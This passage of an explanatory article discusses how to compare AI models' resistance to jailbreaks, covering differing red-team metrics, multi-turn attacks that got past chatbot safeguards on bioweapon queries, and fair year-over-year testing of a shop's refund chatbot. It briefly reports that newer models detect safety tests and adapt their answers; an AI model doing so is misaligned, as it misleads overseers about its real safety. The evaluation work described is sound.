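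Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out areas such as bias, where the right response is a matter of judgement. It tests closed models through the developers' own services, but runs downloadable models without separate safety filters. Testing without filters is realistic because an attacker who downloads a model can leave them out. But a company that runs a downloadable model with its own filters may get better protection than the score suggests.

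### Why the rankings can differ

The effort an attack takes and the chance of a break can rank models in opposite orders, as two invented models show. With model X, one technique in a thousand works on 80 per cent of harmful requests, and the rest never work. With model Y, every technique works on 5 per cent of requests. A single attempt with a random technique succeeds 0.08 per cent of the time on X and 5 per cent of the time on Y, so X looks much safer. But an attacker who searches long enough will find the technique that works reliably on X, and no such technique exists for Y, so Y is safer by FAR.AI's measure.

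Both rankings are valid. A company that expects many clumsy attempts should care more about the chance that each one succeeds, while a government worried about a few patient attackers should care more about how hard it is to find a reliable technique. The shop, whose customers are mostly honest, should also check how often a model refuses reasonable requests.

The tests also use different attacks and different standards of success, which helps explain why some headlines seem to contradict each other. In *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Constantin (2026) reported on 27 July that researchers at Cisco had got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation. Two days later, FAR.AI announced that two models had withstood everything it tried. Both results can be true, because getting some forbidden information in one conversation is much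 easier than finding a technique that works on three-quarters of all requests. FAR.AI had also deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

Results from different dates can also be hard to compare. FAR.AI's July results and Gray Swan's November results above have no model in common, so readers can't use them to check one measure against the other.

### Has the model improved?

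Last year, the shop's testers obtained 20 undeserved refunds, and this year they obtained eight. The chatbot may have improved, but the fall is good evidence of that only if several things stayed the same:

- what the testers were trying to achieve, and how hard those goals were;
- the testers' skill, instructions, access and hours;
- the number of attempts per goal, and when testers stopped;
- the definition of success, and how often the judge made each kind of mistake;
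- the chatbot's filters, tools and other settings, unless the shop wants to test the effect of changing them.

The time testers had is easy to overlook when comparing results. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a new model (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). If the shop's testers found 20 faults in two weeks last year and eight in three days this year, they found faults faster this year, even though the total was lower.

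The developer may have trained the chatbot to refuse the specific messages that worked last year, so the shop needs to try new attacks as well as the old ones to find out whether the chatbot has become harder to fool.

The best solution is to keep last year's version and test it again alongside the new one. The same testers attack both versions in random order, without knowing which is which, and the same judges score the results. The shop then doesn't have to recreate last year's conditions. Testers may carry a trick from one version to the other, so half should start with the old version and half with the new.

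Even careful testing may not give a single answer to whether one model's safeguards are better than another's. Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Among the expert's combinations, the number of universal jailbreaks for biological threats fell from ten to zero, but the number was similar or higher in the other four areas. Taken alone, the biological result suggests that the safeguards improved, while the total from the random search suggests that they got worse.

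The test conditions also differed slightly, as Grok 4.3 could write up to about 8,000 tokens (pieces of words) per response and Grok 4.5 about 30,000. Timm and colleagues found that the lower limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1 per cent of responses, so it probably made little difference. They were right to report it, because a lower limit could matter much more in a test that needs long answers.

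Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) suggests publishing the success rate for each type of attack with every release. It also recommends that people review any model whose results under two test conditions differ by more than 15 percentage points. Cisco sells AI security products, and the 15-point threshold looks rather arbitrary, but breaking down the results would catch a case like Grok's.

Tests have to change when they become too easy for newer models, and changing them can affect the scores. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its Intelligence Index, which measures what models can do rather than how safe they are. It added two tests, upgraded three and removed three others. The lead of the best closed models over the best downloadable ones grew from 3 points to 12, and much of that increase presumably came from the new tests. The company also launched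 a separate index that tracks progress on one continuous scale. A red team can get similar continuity on a small scale by running the old and new tests together for one release before retiring the old ones.

Scores could also improve because models have become better at spotting tests. OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a headline on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page. Making two exercises more consistent would not remove this problem.

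A yes-or-no result can hide progress. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies said that his team, which tests safeguards with most of the leading developers, had broken every frontier model, but that doing so had become much harder. A test that records only whether experts can break the model would give the same result every year. The shop should therefore record whether its testers got an undeserved refund and how many hours the first one took.
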